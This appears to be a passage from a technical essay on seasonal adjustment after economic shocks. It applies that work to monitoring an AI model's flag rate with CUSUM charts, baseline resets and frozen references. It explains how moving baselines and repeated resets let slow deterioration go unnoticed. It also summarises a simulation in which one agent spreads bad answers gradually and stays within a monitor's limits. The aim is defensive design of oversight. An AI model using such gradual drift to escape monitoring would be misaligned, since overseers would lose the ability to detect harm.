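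*Unseasonal Seasonals?* (Wright, 2013) estimated the size of this error by replacing actual employment during the worst months with a steady decline of about 550,000 jobs a month, then redoing the seasonal adjustment of 152 series. The comparison suggests that the official figures were too low by more than 100,000 jobs in late 2009 and too high by a similar amount in early 2010. The error shrank each year and was small by 2013. A second method, which treated all of 2008 and 2009 as missing and added a level shift in January 2010, gave a similar result.

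Wright showed the mechanism with a simpler experiment, adding 1% to employment in the first three months of 2007. The adjusted figures rose by only 0.8% because the seasonal factors absorbed the rest. The following January, the adjusted figures were about 0.15% too low, and the effect took roughly three years to fade. The shock also changed the adjusted figures for earlier years, as the pandemic did in the ordinary BLS review.

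Wright recommends averaging over more years, so that one bad winter counts for less. Most of the 152 series used a filter that puts 87% of the weight on five years. The longest moving average available would have been best for 98 of them by one statistical criterion. However, longer averages adapt more slowly when a pattern really changes. For example, couriers hired more people each December as online Christmas shopping grew, and even the existing filters were slow to reflect this.

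In comments published with Wright's paper, Richard Tiller and Thomas Nardone of BLS object to the word "bias" because nobody can observe the true seasonal component needed to measure one. BLS's own studies, which used the standard tools for outliers and level shifts, had found no serious distortion. They also point out that longer filters reduce Wright's estimate of the echo only slightly, and that an agency becomes less transparent when it replaces data with judgement.

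Wright had already criticised one of those BLS studies for using ramps that ran on average from October 2007 to May 2010, which do not account for the concentration of job losses in a single winter. That criticism seems right. But Wright accepts that a statistical agency has good reasons to limit such interventions, since its figures influence elections. The proposed compromise is for agencies to publish unadjusted data too, so that users can make their own corrections. In 2010, the Federal Reserve did correct its industrial production figures for the recession.

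James Stock, the other commentator, tested whether the seasonal patterns were changing. His tests rejected a constant pattern for 48% of the series, but the changes seemed small on average, which supports longer filters. The choice of filter mattered less once the recession was further in the past. Wright (2014), in *Alternative Seasonal Adjustments Finds Small Difference from Official Numbers*, compares monthly job growth under a longer filter with the official figures from June 2013 to May 2014. The two differ by 11,000 jobs on average and never by more than 28,000.

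In *Reasonable Seasonals?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021), David Lucca and Jonathan Wright repeated the official seasonal adjustment of payroll employment but excluded every month from March 2020 onward when estimating the seasonal factors. BLS had excluded less data. It treated sectors with about 90% of employment as outliers in April 2020, and that share then fell slowly. The two versions differed by more than 100,000 jobs in some months. Lucca and Wright therefore expected official job growth to be too high by roughly 90,000 a month in March and April 2021, and the error to reverse after the summer. They call this small compared with the effects of the pandemic and with the monthly job growth needed to return to full employment. They also find that BLS's repairs had greatly reduced the pandemic's distortion of the adjusted data.

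They suggest that it might be better to mask every reading until the economy settles, and then restart the factors with a level shift. This avoids the echo but delays learning any new pattern. The delay matters little for an AI monitor, because a weekly pattern repeats 52 times a year, so masking until the rate settles and then shifting the level is a sensible default after a long disturbance.

### Rival methods and the same shock

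Abeln and Jacobs (2022), in *COVID-19 and Seasonal Adjustment*, asked whether a different method would have needed less repair. They compared the agencies' standard program, X-13ARIMA-SEATS, with STL and their own method, CAMPLET, using Dutch GDP and weekly US unemployment claims up to early 2021. STL smooths the data with local regressions and gives extreme readings less weight. CAMPLET adjusts each reading using only past data and never revises the result.

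With default settings, both the standard program and CAMPLET attributed part of the collapse in Dutch GDP in the second quarter of 2020 to the season, so their seasonally adjusted figures were higher than the raw figure. STL needed no special treatment, and its adjusted claims followed the raw claims almost exactly through the crisis, while CAMPLET treated part of the spike in claims as seasonal. Abeln and Jacobs expected later revisions to lower the adjusted claims for the crisis weeks, as the methods reassigned part of the shock to the trend or the season.

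Two real series can't show which method is most accurate, because nobody knows their true seasonal components. Abeln and Jacobs call for simulations in which the researcher knows these components. An AI operator can easily run one by taking a quiet stretch of the record, adding an artificial fault of known size and length, and checking which reset rule produces a baseline closest to the one calculated without the fault.

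CAMPLET's rule for outliers is also worth borrowing. After an outlier, the method temporarily slows the updating of its seasonal pattern. If the outlier recurs one cycle later, the method treats this as a change in the pattern and adapts faster. For the assistant, one high Saturday would not prompt a revision of the Saturday average, but a second the following week would.

### When the baseline follows the rate upward

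Frequent resets can hide a steady deterioration. Suppose the assistant's flag rate starts at 2.0% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, and the operator resets the baseline every month. The difference between two monthly averages has a standard error of 0.18 points. If the alarm limit is three standard errors, or 0.55 points, the chance of any alarm in a year is only about 8%, even though the rate rises to 3.2%.

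A daily CUSUM against the same monthly baseline would do a little better. The rate is always about 0.1 points above the latest baseline, which shortens the mean time between alarms from 931 days to about 140. But an operator who investigates an alarm and finds the rate barely above last month's will probably dismiss the alarm as false.

Moving baselines also absorb sudden changes. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* proves that once a moving window contains only readings from after a shift, the chance of an alarm returns to what it was before the shift. A CUSUM has the same weakness if its operator estimates the baseline from a moving window. The assistant's chart takes 38 days on average to detect a rise of 0.2 points, so a baseline built from the last four weeks would often absorb the rise before the chart detected it.

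### Agents that are supposed to change

A fixed baseline doesn't work for some systems because they are meant to learn. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* simulates five AI agents that question one another and store the answers. Forty of their questions have permanent answers, and another ten have answers that change from time to time. Agents that never replaced a stored answer soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that updated their memories did much better, but the group's behaviour kept changing.

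The monitor reduces all the agents' replies at each step to a single number that reflects the group's overall behavior. Limits fixed during steps 100 to 300 produced repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Limits based on the latest 200 steps adjusted as the group's behavior changed and mostly avoided these false alarms.

The researchers then made one agent give bad answers. When the agent changed abruptly, the moving limits produced several alarms in a row. When it changed gradually, the group's number mostly stayed inside the limits, even as the other agents' accuracy fell and settled at a lower level. The researchers conclude that fixed baselines flag legitimate learning, while adaptive ones miss harm that develops slowly. They conjecture that no monitor can avoid both problems against every adversary.

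Their proof for adaptive limits assumes independent readings from a stable process, which they acknowledge is untrue even of their own simulation. They also replaced the language model with a cheaper stand-in to measure how often alarms occur. Regardless of these details, the absorption will occur with any baseline estimated only from recent data.

The conjecture is less discouraging for an operator who has other evidence. Legitimate learning doesn't change the right answers to the forty permanent questions, so a fixed minimum accuracy on those questions would allow for learning and could still catch an agent that was spreading wrong answers to them. The ten changing questions need a regularly updated answer key.

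### Protection against quiet resets

The simplest safeguard is a frozen reference from the last approved release, which monthly resets don't change. In the slow-rise example, comparing each monthly average with the frozen 2.0% would usually trigger an alarm in the fifth or sixth month. The reference should include the replies as well as the average, so that a new scorer can label them again. Every accepted change keeps triggering the alarm, however, so the company has to issue a new reference from time to time. Keeping the first reference as well lets the company notice when a series of small approved changes adds up.

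An absolute limit doesn't depend on any baseline, so resetting the baseline doesn't change it. The company might decide that a four-week average above 3.0% is unacceptable because of the harm to users or because human reviewers couldn't keep up. But such a limit detects changes late. The slow rise would reach it only in the tenth month, and a jump from 2.0% to 2.9% would never reach it.

The operator can run the frozen reference alongside a recent baseline, as with the second chart for slow drift, but should never reset both on the same day. Otherwise the two give no more protection than a single baseline.

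Documenting a reset takes very little effort. For each one, the operator should record the old and new averages, the date of the change, the evidence for its cause, who accepted it, and the running total of all resets since the release. If a total above 0.5 points needs approval from someone outside the monitoring team, that person will learn of the slow rise at the sixth reset. Scheduling routine re-estimation in advance, as BLS does with its annual reviews, also helps, because an operator who can reset at any time will be tempted to do so whenever an alarm is inconvenient.

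The frozen reference seems the most valuable of these safeguards because it measures the total change directly. The absolute limit is a useful backup in case the reference was taken when something was already wrong.

### A reset for the assistant

Suppose an update makes the assistant answer medication questions it used to refuse. The flag rate rises and the CUSUM chart raises an alarm. Replies to the fixed questions have changed, but stored replies still get the same labels and the mix of requests is the same, so the system is the cause. Doctors read a sample of the newly flagged replies and find them acceptable, and the company decides to keep the update.

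The operator takes the release day as the change point and excludes the readings from then until the alarm. Those readings triggered the alarm by being high, so they probably exaggerate the rise. The operator then collects two full weeks of new readings, which average 2.4%.

The old average has to go. With six months of old data and two weeks of new data, pooling would help only if the shift were below about 0.19 points, even after allowing for autocorrelation. The weekly pattern stays, at 0.2 points above the average on weekdays and 0.5 below it at weekends. The standard deviation needs a small correction, because sampling noise grows with the rate:

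$$\sqrt{\frac{0.024\times0.976}{2000}}\approx0.34\text{ points}.$$

Adding the 0.25 points of day-to-day variation from the old record gives $\sqrt{0.34^2+0.25^2}$, or about 0.42 points.

Two weeks of readings are worth only about five independent ones, so the new average is uncertain by 0.20 points. The false alarm rate of the old chart no longer applies. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* says that calibration guarantees may need to be rebuilt after a break. If the operator kept the usual $k=0.5$, they would need a threshold of about 21 to limit false alarms to one in 931 days when the new average is one standard error too low. A rise of one standard deviation would then take six weeks to detect. It is better to look only for large changes at first and tighten the chart in stages.

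| New data | Uncertainty of the average | Provisional CUSUM | Further rise it is set to catch | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.20 points | $k=1$, $h=4.7$ | 0.85 points | 5 days |
| 8 weeks | 0.10 points | $k=0.5$, $h=8$ | 0.42 points | 16 days |
| 6 months | 0.05 points | $k=0.5$, $h=6.3$ | 0.42 points | 13 days |

All three charts run for an average of about 931 days before a false alarm, even if the average is one standard error too low. The real figure will be shorter because the calculation treats future readings as independent. The delays assume that the average is right.

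During the first eight weeks, a further rise of 0.4 points could go unnoticed for a month or more. The operator can partly compensate for this by scoring more replies, running the fixed questions more often, and leaving 5% of users on the old version for comparison. The absolute limit of 3.0% also stays in force. The frozen reference remains at 2.0%, with a note that the company has accepted 0.4 points of the difference.

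At eight weeks, the operator checks whether the weekend gap and the standard deviation still fit the new readings, and replaces them if they clearly don't. If the average has moved to 2.5%, the operator can correct the provisional figure without treating the shift as another change, because 0.1 points is well within the original uncertainty.

This schedule assumes that nothing else changes for six months. A company that ships an update every week may never get past the first stage, and a baseline built from its live traffic will always be provisional. The company has to rely mainly on comparing each version with the previous one on the same days and with the frozen reference on the same questions.
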